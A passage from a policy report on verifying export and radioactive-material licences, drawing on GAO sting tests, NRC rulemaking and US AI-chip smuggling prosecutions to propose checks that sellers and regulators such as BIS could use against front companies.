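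Retraining might prevent the third official's mistake, but it would not stop buyers from using altered copies of licences. GAO therefore recommended adding category 3 material to the national tracking and licensing databases and making sellers confirm category 3 licences with the regulator. It also asked the NRC to consider a security review at each unknown applicant's site. The NRC neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations, and maintained that its existing rules were adequate. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), GAO was still pressing in April 2020 for changes it had recommended in its 2016 report. GAO tested sellers again in 2022.

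### A procedure for checking applicants

The tests suggest six checks for anyone vetting a licence application:

1. Existence: find the company in the official register, then look for evidence that it has traded. GAO had incorporated its 2007 companies, so the register alone would have cleared them. Kutz and his colleagues thought that a web search or a few calls to local offices would have raised serious doubts.
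2. Premises: visit the address and see whether the business could operate there. Promises about future building work should lead to another visit, not a licence.
3. People: confirm who the managers and technical staff are, and call their former employers. The official should find the phone numbers independently, since an impostor can put a friend's number on the form.
4. Need: ask what work the goods are for, and see contracts or speak to customers. The quantity should fit the work.
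5. Money: find out who is paying. GAO's suppliers checked its credit, but only to make sure that they would get their money. A front company can have plenty of cash from the buyer it conceals, so the source matters more than the amount.
6. Consistency: compare the answers with each other and with outside records. In 2007 the application described an office and a storage facility, and the address was a postal box.

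| Attempt | Result | Check that stopped it, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2007 | Licence after 28 days | Premises; existence or consistency would probably have been enough |
| Maryland, 2007 | GAO withdrew | Premises, as soon as the examiner announced a visit |
| Regulator that asked for a business licence, 2015 | Refused | Premises, existence and people |
| Regulator that asked about the garage door, 2015 | Refused | Premises and consistency |
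| State that handed over the licence, 2015 | Licence at the end of the visit | Premises, if the official had rejected promises |
| Altered copies, 2007 and 2015 | Suppliers agreed to sell | None of the six; the seller must ask the regulator |

The official should not issue the licence until all the answers are back. In 2015, one regulator reported its doubts about the safety officer's work history only the day after the visit, which would have been too late if the official had handed over the licence on the spot.

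Some checks depend on secrecy more than others. An applicant who knows that the examiner will search the web can put up a website in an afternoon. Maryland's visits were long-standing policy, but the visit still stopped GAO, because faking a working business is much harder than filling in a form.

Visits are practical when there are few new applicants. At the time of the 2007 test, the NRC issued about 200 new licences a year, and the states together issued about 800.

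### Repeated attempts

An impostor who is refused can apply again under another name. If each application succeeds with probability *p*, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* applications succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for sampling chips in an inspection.

One application in three succeeded in the 2016 test. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five applications succeeds is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87 per cent. If officials stopped nine false applications in ten, the chance would still be 41 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, they would have to stop about 99 in 100.

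Three trials are too few to establish a success rate, however. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in three runs from just under 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The chance of at least one success in five tries would be about 4 per cent at the bottom of that range and almost 100 per cent at the top. GAO also chose the states deliberately, one of them partly for its history of weak regulation, and warned that its sample did not represent the country.

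Real attempts would not be independent either. An impostor can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance next time. Regulators can learn too, if they tell each other about suspicious applications. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 50 per cent chance that officials recognise the people behind it and block everything they submit later. The chance of being refused but not recognised is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so each further try is only a third as likely to happen as the one before. The chance of success within five tries becomes

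1/3 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81) ≈ 50 per cent.

Sharing refusals could help a great deal, even if officials recognised the people behind them only half the time. Officials would need to compare names, addresses, phone numbers and sources of money across applications, including withdrawn ones. In 2007 the NRC and Maryland received almost the same application in the same month, and comparing the two might have raised questions about both.

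### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

BIS could use the same six checks on chip buyers. Chip sellers want orders as much as the suppliers GAO tested did. GAO also reached a higher category by ordering from two suppliers, and a smuggler can similarly build up a cluster from separate orders.

Suppose Brackwater Compute, an invented company in Penang, wants to buy 100 eight-chip H100 servers from Larkfield Servers, the Texas company in the earlier example. At the prices given earlier, the 800 chips alone would cost $8 million to $32 million. GAO's 45 gauges would have cost about as much as the chips in one server. An official can reasonably ask a new company where it got $8 million, and the answer should reveal more than it would for a builder spending $25,000 on five gauges. But a sale this large also gives Larkfield a much stronger reason not to ask questions.

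The visit would need to check different things. A legitimate buyer's data centre may be empty until its servers arrive, so an empty building proves less than it did in GAO's test. If Brackwater rents space in someone else's data centre, it may have only an office of its own, but the official could ask the data-centre operator to confirm the lease. The official could also ask the electricity company whether it has agreed to supply enough power, since 800 H100s and their servers need about a megawatt, not counting cooling.

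Very large chip buyers are few, so officials can spend weeks on each one. That advantage is smaller under the November 2026 rule because it covers even single servers, and many applications will concern companies that BIS has never heard of. The harm from a mistake also varies much more. The licence GAO obtained in 2015 covered one radioactive source, while a single licence for Brackwater would release 800 chips.

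Distance is probably the hardest difference to overcome. An NRC examiner could have driven to West Virginia, but a BIS official would have to arrange a visit to Penang, probably with the Malaysian government's cooperation, and check company and employment records in another legal system. The application would also normally come from Larkfield, as the exporter. Larkfield could pass on Brackwater's false answers in good faith, so BIS would have to question the buyer as well as the applicant.

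GAO's companies were also easy to expose. They had no customers or real staff, and in 2015 GAO made no effort to disguise the empty units. Someone spending millions of dollars on smuggled chips could afford a furnished office and real employees, or buy through a front company that already has a genuine business. Officials stopped two of GAO's three applications in 2015, but the same checks would probably stop a smaller share of applications from such smugglers.

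## Confirming at the point of sale that a licence is genuine

A buyer who would fail an official's checks can skip the application and show the seller a forged licence. The seller usually sees only a copy supplied by the buyer, who has the most to gain by changing it. Only the issuer knows for certain what it approved and for whom, so the seller has to check with it.

In its 2007 and 2015 tests, GAO altered genuine licences and got suppliers to agree to sell, but stopped before delivery. It took its next test as far as a delivery.

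### GAO's 2022 test

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators set up shell companies and searched the internet for suppliers of radioactive material. They asked about stock, prices and shipping, using only publicly available information and technology. Then they forged a licence and sent a copy to two American suppliers. Both sent invoices, took payment and shipped a category 3 quantity.

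At each delivery, a GAO investigator posing as the shell company's representative inspected the package to confirm that it came from the right supplier, then refused it, so the material never left the control of the supplier or the shipper. GAO's photographs of the packages date from November 2021 and March 2022. GAO would not tell Physics Today which isotopes it had bought (*Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials*, 2022).

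Two attempts, both successful, are too few to show how often a forgery works. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 16 per cent to 100 per cent. Even a 16 per cent success rate would be bad, because a forger can keep trying new suppliers.

### The category gap

Neither supplier appears to have broken a rule. US regulations require sellers to verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. Under the rule as it stood in July 2026 (eCFR, *Transfer of byproduct material*), a seller can do this by reading a copy of the licence, or by accepting a written statement from the buyer that gives the licence number, issuer and expiry date. Sellers may also confirm the licence with the regulator if they have no other method readily available or want to be sure.

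The rule for larger quantities is much stricter. NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to check every sale with the issuing regulator or with the NRC's online License Verification System. If the seller can reach neither in an emergency, it may accept the buyer's written statement, but must confirm it by the end of the next business day. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities because it knew the suppliers would have to check.

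The NRC's records had a similar gap. Its tracking system covered only category 1 and 2 sources. Its licensing database included every licence for those categories, but 30 of the 39 states that did their own licensing had not entered their licences for smaller quantities. A supplier looking up a category 3 licence from one of those states would have found nothing and had to call the state.

GAO again urged the NRC to make suppliers confirm category 3 licences with the regulator, and this time asked it to act immediately. NRC officials agreed that they had the power to order this but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. NRC spokesman David McIntyre told Physics Today that imposing new requirements at once could disrupt safe medical, academic and industrial uses. In July 2022, the NRC instead reminded suppliers that they were allowed to call the regulator to confirm a licence.

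### A tied vote

The NRC's staff drafted a rule. NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) explains that it would have made sellers of category 3 quantities check the buyer's licence with the verification system or the issuer. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that two of the four commissioners approved the draft and two approved only part of it. In March 2024 the Commission announced that it could not reach a decision, and the draft lapsed. The Commission had also split two to two in 2009, over tracking category 3 sources.

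The two commissioners who objected thought the risk was too small to justify the expense. Caputo (2024), in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, put the net cost at $23.1 million, spread over more than 4,000 licence holders, with no quantified security benefit. She cited a single reported event involving a category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. Wright (2024), in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, saw no evidence of a threat, vulnerability or consequence that would justify the extra checks.

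The shortage of reported events is weak evidence that forgery is rare, since a supplier who has accepted a forged licence doesn't know there is anything to report. The rule would cost $23.1 million, which is small beside the possible damage. In 2019, an accident at the University of Washington with about one curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, cost $156 million in clean-up and other expenses. The rule would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such loss by 15 percentage points. If a dirty bomb would cost $2 billion, which is at the low end of GAO's "billions", a cut of just over one point would be enough, though nobody has shown that the rule would achieve even that. The NRC does not do this calculation, because it bases its security rules on radiation's health effects and leaves out economic damage.

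In July 2026, four years after GAO's report, sellers of category 3 material could still rely on a copy of the buyer's licence. An amendment that the NRC (2026) proposed in May would keep that option and extend it to a new type of licence that some buyers could get by registering. The NRC also wants to relax several security duties for categories 1 and 2, but the changes listed in its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) do not affect the duty to verify licences.

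### Calling the issuer or searching its records

The simplest way for a seller to confirm that a licence is genuine is to call the issuer. The seller looks up the issuer's phone number on an official website, because the number printed on a forged licence could belong to an accomplice. It then gives the issuer the licence number, the buyer's name and address, and the goods and quantity ordered. NRC's *Manual License Verification Procedure* takes this approach. The seller contacts a help desk, the regulator that issued the licence checks the order against it, and the seller must keep the answer on file.

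Confirming a licence by phone takes little effort, but somebody has to make the call every time. In 2006 GAO reported that its investigators had brought radioactive material into the United States with a fraudulent licence. US customs took corrective action, but GAO found in both 2008 and 2018 that customs had not carried it out properly.

With a central database, the seller can look up the official licence. NRC's *Conceptual Overview of the License Verification Process* sets out the steps for category 1 and 2 material. The supplier enters details from the buyer's copy, and the system finds the official licence and compares the buyer's recorded holdings with its limit. If the buyer is already over the limit, the supplier sees a message to contact the regulator. Otherwise, the supplier sees an image of the official licence to compare with the copy. If the two suppliers in GAO's 2007 test had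 been able to do this, they would have seen that the NRC had approved five gauges.

Sellers can rely on a licence database only if its entries are complete and accurate. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*, a 2025 reply to GAO, reports that 13 states had chosen the NRC's licensing database as their main system, while the others could keep using their own. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System* (2025) concluded that the database worked as designed and that users were generally satisfied, but that its licensing and inspection modules lacked good-quality data. If sellers often fail to find genuine licences in the database, they will get used to approving sales without a match.

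### Signing the licence

A digital signature lets the seller check a licence without contacting anyone. The issuer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the secret key with the text of the licence to produce a long number, the signature, which it attaches to the licence. The seller's software uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the text. If someone changes even one digit of the quantity, the test fails, and nobody can make a valid new signature without the secret key. The seller must get the public key from the issuer, since a forger could supply a false licence with a key that matches it.

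The NRC has been working on something similar. Its staff compared several security features and found QR codes and tokens the most promising for the cost. A token is typically a code that stands for a record in the issuer's system. A QR code is a way of printing data, so it helps only if it contains a signature or links to the issuer's record. The NRC had planned to test both features by the end of September 2025 but postponed the work. As of March 2026, it expected to finish in early 2027, according to GAO.

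A valid signature does not show whether the issuer has since revoked the licence. If the licence that a state revoked after GAO's 2015 test had been signed, it would still have passed a signature check, because its text had not changed. Sellers therefore need an up-to-date list of revoked licences, or licences that expire quickly. They also need to confirm that the customer is the company named on the licence, because anyone can copy a signed file.

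### One licence, three sellers

Suppose Brackwater Compute, the invented company in Penang, has a genuine licence to buy 1,000 H100s (125 eight-chip servers) but wants 3,000 chips. It could change the quantity on the licence to 3,000 and send the altered licence to Larkfield Servers. Or it could use the unaltered licence to order 1,000 chips from each of three sellers.

| What the seller does | Chips shipped if Brackwater alters the licence | Chips shipped if it shows the genuine licence to three sellers |
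|---|---|---|
| Reads the copy | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Calls the issuer | 0 | 3,000, unless the issuer keeps count |
| Looks up the licence in a database | 0 | 3,000 |
| Checks a digital signature | 0 | 3,000 |
| Draws on a shared balance | 0 | 1,000 |

When Brackwater reuses the genuine licence, each of the three sellers sees an order for 1,000 chips and a valid licence for that number, with a correct signature. None of the sellers has made a mistake, but together they ship 2,000 chips too many, worth $20 million to $80 million at the prices given earlier.

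A running balance prevents this because all the sellers draw on the same figure:

chips left = chips licensed − chips reserved or shipped.

Larkfield asks to reserve 1,000 chips, and the system approves the request and reduces the balance to zero. When the second and third sellers ask for 1,000 each, the system refuses. If Larkfield's sale falls through, Larkfield cancels the reservation and the chips become available again. Sellers need to see only a yes or a no, so they don't learn who else is supplying Brackwater.

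The system must check how many chips the licence still allows and subtract the order in one step, before anything ships. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's tracking system for radioactive sources gives companies until the end of the next business day to record a sale. If chip sellers had the same deadline, three sellers could check the same licence on Monday morning, see 1,000 chips available and each ship 1,000. The licence would be overdrawn by 2,000 chips, but the records might not show it until Tuesday evening, after the chips had shipped.

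The NRC's verification system comes close to keeping a running balance for category 1 and 2 material, but it flags only buyers who are already over their limit. NRC officials told GAO that licences were too complex for a fully automated check, which would have to calculate how much more each buyer could acquire. That calculation should be easier for chips, because a chip licence can state a total from which each sale is subtracted. A licence for radioactive material instead limits how much a company may hold at one time, so the amount it can still buy rises when it disposes of some.

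### How chip sellers check BIS licences

BIS's system avoids part of the problem because the exporter normally applies for the licence and gets the decision directly from BIS. If Larkfield wants to ship to Brackwater, it doesn't need to trust a document from Brackwater, since the licence is in Larkfield's own account. Larkfield must also give the licence number in its electronic export declaration, and customs can compare the number with BIS's records.

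Reusing one licence with several exporters is harder too, since each exporter normally needs its own licence. If three companies apply to send Brackwater 1,000 chips each, BIS receives all three applications and can add them up. But it has to notice that they concern the same buyer, which is difficult if Brackwater orders through companies with different names.

Resellers abroad are more exposed to false claims that a sale is licensed. A reseller in Singapore that sells Larkfield's servers on to a company in Malaysia may need US permission for the second sale, and the buyer or another trader may claim to have it already. The reseller cannot check the licence in a public register, because BIS keeps licensing information confidential. It can ask BIS, or ask the original exporter what the exporter's licence allows. How often resellers do either is unclear, and GAO does not appear to have tested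 them as it tested suppliers of radioactive material.

BIS could help by offering a service where a reseller enters the licence number, parties, product and quantity, and learns only whether they match BIS's record. This would reveal very little that is not already on the reseller's copy of the licence. Connecting the service to a running balance of the quantity left on each licence would also stop a trader from using one re-export licence with several resellers.

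When a sale requires no licence, such as one to an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia, the seller has no licence to verify. A smuggler may find it easier to pose as an American buyer than to forge a BIS licence.

### Genuine licences granted on false facts

None of these methods would have exposed the invented company that the NRC licensed in 2007. A call, a database search or a signature check would have confirmed that the licence was genuine and covered five gauges.

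Verification would still have limited the damage. With a running balance, GAO could have bought only five gauges in total from its suppliers, instead of the 45 that its altered copy made possible. If BIS believed a false application for 1,000 chips, a balance would limit the loss to that number. Officials can reduce the loss further by licensing a new buyer for a small first quantity and inspecting those chips before approving more.

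## Detecting front companies that buy AI chips

In the main chip-smuggling cases, according to the Justice Department, the buyers or people acting for them claimed that the chips would stay in the United States or go to a country such as Malaysia, to which exporters could then send them without a licence. The department's accounts of these cases mention no forged licences. A seller who believed the buyer's claim had no licence to verify, and BIS had no application to examine. Before the chips shipped, the seller was often the only one able to notice that the buyer was false.

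### A property company in Tampa

Janford Realtor LLC, of Tampa, Florida, never handled a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled the company and used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They charged both men in November 2025, along with Jing Chen and Brian Raymond. Raymond's Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips.

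Prosecutors say that the group sent 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which contained 50 H200s (an upgraded H100 with more memory) and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s. The group allegedly lied about the destination, never applied for a licence and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

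FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked why Janford, a local property company, was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. Any seller could have asked a similar question on seeing the company's name. But Raymond, who allegedly sold to Janford, is himself a defendant. Tom's Hardware identifies his company as Bitworks, a distributor, and reports that it had acquired the hardware legally.

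The firms that sold to Bitworks saw an ordinary trade customer. To find Janford, they would have had to ask who Bitworks's customers were and then check them too. Raymond had also consulted for Corvex, an AI cloud company, and was about to become an employee there. Corvex told Fortune (2025) that it had no part in the alleged scheme and had withdrawn the job offer.

### A dormant company in Houston

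Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors say the shipping papers misdescribed the goods and the recipients, and that more than $50 million in transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

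Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*. Hao Global bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News, drawing on court papers, puts the payments to that supplier at $53 million. It reports that the company was dormant from 2014 until October 2024 and had a vacant office suite and a fake address. There was also a written acknowledgement of the export rules, which evidently did not prevent the exports.

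The supplier was therefore selling a very large quantity of AI chips to a company that had only just become active again. It could probably have discovered this by visiting the office or asking for the previous year's accounts. The Chinese money might have been harder to detect. If Hao Global paid from its own American account, the supplier would have had to ask for the company's bank statements to trace the source.

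The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for somebody else, and claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

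Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly organised inspections of the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong and discussed giving US officials false information about the customer. Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. The relabelling happened after the sale, so a seller could not have seen it, but the seller could have asked the straw purchasers what they wanted the chips for.

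### Two Thai companies and a suspicious email

The sellers did notice something wrong in the case of Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. The chips in 600 of the servers needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there.

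In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million towards the order. While the hardware company was preparing a compliance review, he asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails. The company replied that Zheng's business was in China and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai buyer among the recipients. In February the chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through.

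In April 2024, English tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller, allegedly on behalf of a second Thai company. He signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. This deal also failed, though the Justice Department does not explain why. The same man acting for two different Thai companies within six months should have been a warning sign in itself. But another seller would not have known about the first order unless the hardware company had reported it to BIS and BIS had passed on a warning.

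Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, and the accusations were then unproved. An Nvidia statement in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* cited the case as evidence "that our due diligence process works well". According to prosecutors, it did work here, because the hardware company read its emails carefully and the chip manufacturer tried to confirm the buyer's story. The signed certificates didn't help, since English allegedly signed two false ones.

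### Earthmade Computer

The largest of these cases by value is that of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, who allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. FBI agents and other investigators built the case, and police arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

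Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others gave American manufacturers false documents naming end users in Malaysia and Singapore. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 H100 servers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged accomplices emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

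*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move other people's servers and have no use for that many of their own. But the money went to Earthmade, so the manufacturers may have seen only ordinary payments from an American reseller. Earthmade's bank was better placed to notice the shipping companies' payments, but it may not have known that the customers were supposed to be Malaysian data centres. A manufacturer could have found the mismatch between the payers and the supposed customers by asking Earthmade for its contract with each end user and proof that the end user had paid.

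Kovar called Earthmade in October 2026 and reached a recorded message from a man who gave his name as Greg. This is weak evidence of the company's size two years earlier, but a supplier could have learned something from a similar call before deciding whether to sell it millions of dollars' worth of servers. Lui's case was the most recent of the American ones, and prosecutors had asked the court to hold him without bail, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

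### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore treats a lie to a seller as fraud. Its police arrested three men in February 2025 and accused them of false representation in shipments of Nvidia technology to Malaysia and possibly on to China, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. A fraud charge helps a country that does not itself ban the export, because prosecutors can focus on what the buyer told the supplier and may not have to prove that the servers reached China.

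Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Business Times values the 74 servers at nearly $40 million. Nvidia requires buyers of such servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept in-person inspections. The Business Times reports that the group allegedly worked with an Nvidia employee and with staff at Super Micro, a server maker, even though both companies were supposed to be checking buyers.

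One of the Taiwanese defendants arranged for a driver to bring a forklift, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in 2025 that nobody could easily divert such large machines.

### The cases compared

| Case | Chips or servers | False claim | Warning sign | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Destination | Property company with no property business | Alleged; four people charged, November 2025 |
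| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Goods and recipients | Dormant company, vacant office, money from China | Admitted; guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, Operation Gatekeeper | Nvidia GPUs | Customers in the US or in countries needing no licence | Straw purchasers | Alleged; both arrested by December 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 and 500 servers; neither completed | Thai companies as purchasers | Nobody from the Thai company on the emails; end user impossible to verify | Alleged; charged, March 2026 |
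| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | End users in Malaysia and Singapore | Payments from shipping companies | Alleged; indictment, September 2026 |
| Singapore | Nvidia technology sent to Malaysia | False representation | Not known | Alleged; three arrests, February 2025 |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of them allegedly sent to China | Probably the place of use | Alleged help from the sellers' own staff | Alleged; nine people charged, August 2026 |

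Some of these entries may be out of date. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that five American prosecutions had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not specify which defendants most of these outcomes involved. The five include the Tampa, Houston and Earthmade cases, and the Department of Justice's case over Super Micro servers, which mainly concerns deception after delivery.

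Sellers stopped only the Thai orders. In the other cases the chips left the seller, and law enforcement either intercepted them or investigated afterwards. The cases can't show how often sellers' checks succeed, because a seller who turns away a suspicious stranger usually creates no court record, and neither does a front company that nobody catches.

The false buyers fall into two groups that need different checks. Earthmade and English listed end users abroad, whom the seller could have tried to contact. Janford and Hao Global were American companies buying from American suppliers, which requires no export licence. The November 2026 licence rule would now cover a sale honestly declared as going to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but it doesn't cover a purchase of chips that will supposedly stay in Florida or Texas.

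### BIS's warning signs

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", in the "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to its export regulations. It wrote most of the list for exports in general, long before AI chips were under control. Among the signs are these:

- The product does not fit the buyer's line of business.
- The customer has little or no business background.
- The customer or its agent is reluctant to say what the product is for.
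- The customer does not know what the product can do but wants it anyway.
- The customer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers would normally finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- Delivery dates are vague, or the shipping route makes no sense for the destination.
- The order names a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, as the final destination.

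The first sign fits Janford, the second fits Hao Global, and the last fits ALX Solutions, another American company in a smuggling case. Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors allege ALX made more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Refusing maintenance is a particularly useful sign for AI servers, because they are expensive to run without it. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*), so a smuggler has little use for a service contract.

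In May 2025 BIS issued additional guidance telling sellers of AI chips to look closely at customers with no record of buying such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and at who ultimately owned those customers. BIS also told sellers to ask whether a data centre had the power, cooling and space for the servers it had ordered.

### Five checks a seller can make

A seller can start by checking the buyer's trading history, which requires evidence of actual business, such as tax filings, audited accounts and customers the seller can phone. An old registration date is not enough, because Hao Global dated back to at least 2014. A very recent date can still be a warning sign. ALX Solutions was allegedly founded shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips it exported.

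It is harder to check who is paying when the chips are sold through a reseller, as the Earthmade case shows. The manufacturer can require the reseller to disclose the end user's name and their contract, with prices blacked out if necessary, and then ask for evidence that the end user is paying. If a third party is paying, somebody should be able to explain why. Resellers will object that the manufacturer could use this information to steal their customers. An independent auditor could read the contract instead and tell the manufacturer only whether the names and quantities match.

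An ownership check identifies the beneficial owner of the company placing the order. It works best against subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because BIS requires a licence for sales to them wherever they are. It would have revealed less about Janford, which two residents of the United States owned. The alleged Chinese buyers were Janford's customers, so no register of its owners would have listed them.

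A site visit should be to the premises where the servers will run. If the servers will be in another company's data centre, the seller can ask the operator to confirm the lease, as an official vetting a licence would, and to say whether the buyer has reserved enough racks. Someone local can do this in a day.

The last check is whether the buyer has enough electricity. According to The Business Times, four Nvidia executives said in spring 2025 that the company checked this. They were speaking to Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They said Nvidia also checked where customers were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen, who took notes, recalls them claiming that these checks made smuggling impossible.

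### Electricity for 1,000 servers

Suppose Brackwater Compute, the invented company in Penang, orders 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers from Larkfield Servers in Texas. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts when it is busy, so together they need

1,000 × 10 kW = 10,000 kW, or 10 megawatts.

Cooling and other equipment also need power. If they add 30 per cent, a reasonable assumption for a modern data centre, Brackwater needs about 13 megawatts, far more than an office or ordinary warehouse can supply. Larkfield can ask for the data centre's agreement with the electricity company, subtract existing tenants' use from the agreed supply, and confirm the remainder with the operator.

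If the building has only 4 megawatts to spare, it can run about 300 of the servers (4,000 kilowatts ÷ 13 kilowatts each). At the prices in the American cases, which work out at about $227,000 to $281,000 a server, Brackwater would have spent $160 million to $200 million on the other 700, which it could not switch on. An honest company might do this if chips were scarce and it expected more power within weeks. Otherwise Larkfield should ask where the 700 are really going.

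By the same calculation, English's first order would have needed 7.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. The chip manufacturer could have asked which Thai data centre had that much power to spare. Lui's 27 servers would have needed only 270 kilowatts, which many data centres could provide without new equipment, so a smuggler can avoid attention by placing small orders. To catch this, a seller has to add up everything a customer has bought, from every reseller, and compare the total with the customer's power supply. Nvidia is better placed to do this than Larkfield because it supplies chips to many server makers.

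A false buyer can also name a real data centre that has plenty of power but no connection with the order, so the operator's confirmation is important. It should state how much power the operator has reserved for this buyer, because the building's total capacity could already be committed to other tenants.

### How much a seller should investigate

US officials have used the electricity check to criticise Nvidia. They said that OBON, a buyer in Thailand, lacked the 100 megawatts its servers needed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026). That is enough power for about 10,000 eight-chip servers at 10 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth were not a "red flag".

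Nvidia has a point about start-ups. Many AI cloud companies are only a few years old, and a rule that treated every young company as a suspect would mostly help the established ones. But a lack of electricity is a separate concern from a company's age. If a buyer says it lacks power because it is still planning to grow, the seller can ask for a signed grid connection agreement, a construction contract and a date, then deliver the servers in batches as the power comes on. An honest start-up would lose little except its place in the queue, which the seller can agree to hold.

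A single warning sign also proves less than it might seem to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one new customer in 100 is a front company, and that a particular sign appears in 80 per cent of front companies and 20 per cent of honest start-ups. The chance that a customer with the sign is a front company is

(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4 per cent.

Three independent signs raise the probability that a customer is a front company to about 39 per cent. Real signs overlap, since a new company will naturally have both a short trading history and an empty building, so the probability would usually be lower. On these figures, a seller who refused every customer with one sign would turn away about 25 honest companies for each front company. Asking a further question costs much less than refusing the sale, and BIS's guidance roughly follows this reasoning.

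Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, argues more broadly that the law requires companies to ask questions, verify the answers and stay out of suspicious deals. Under BIS's guidance, a seller that has seen no warning sign can generally rely on what the customer says, unless a specific rule requires more. Once a sign appears, the seller has to look into it, and if it finds no innocent explanation, it should hold off on the sale or take the matter to BIS. The seller also may not deliberately avoid learning about problems, for instance by telling sales staff not to discuss what the product is for.

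Sellers mainly argue that they cannot investigate as the police can. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). In his written testimony, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Some of the best evidence in the Zheng case supports him, because no seller could have demanded it. Investigators obtained text messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed the price of chips in China, and Zheng told Kelly not to mention the country.

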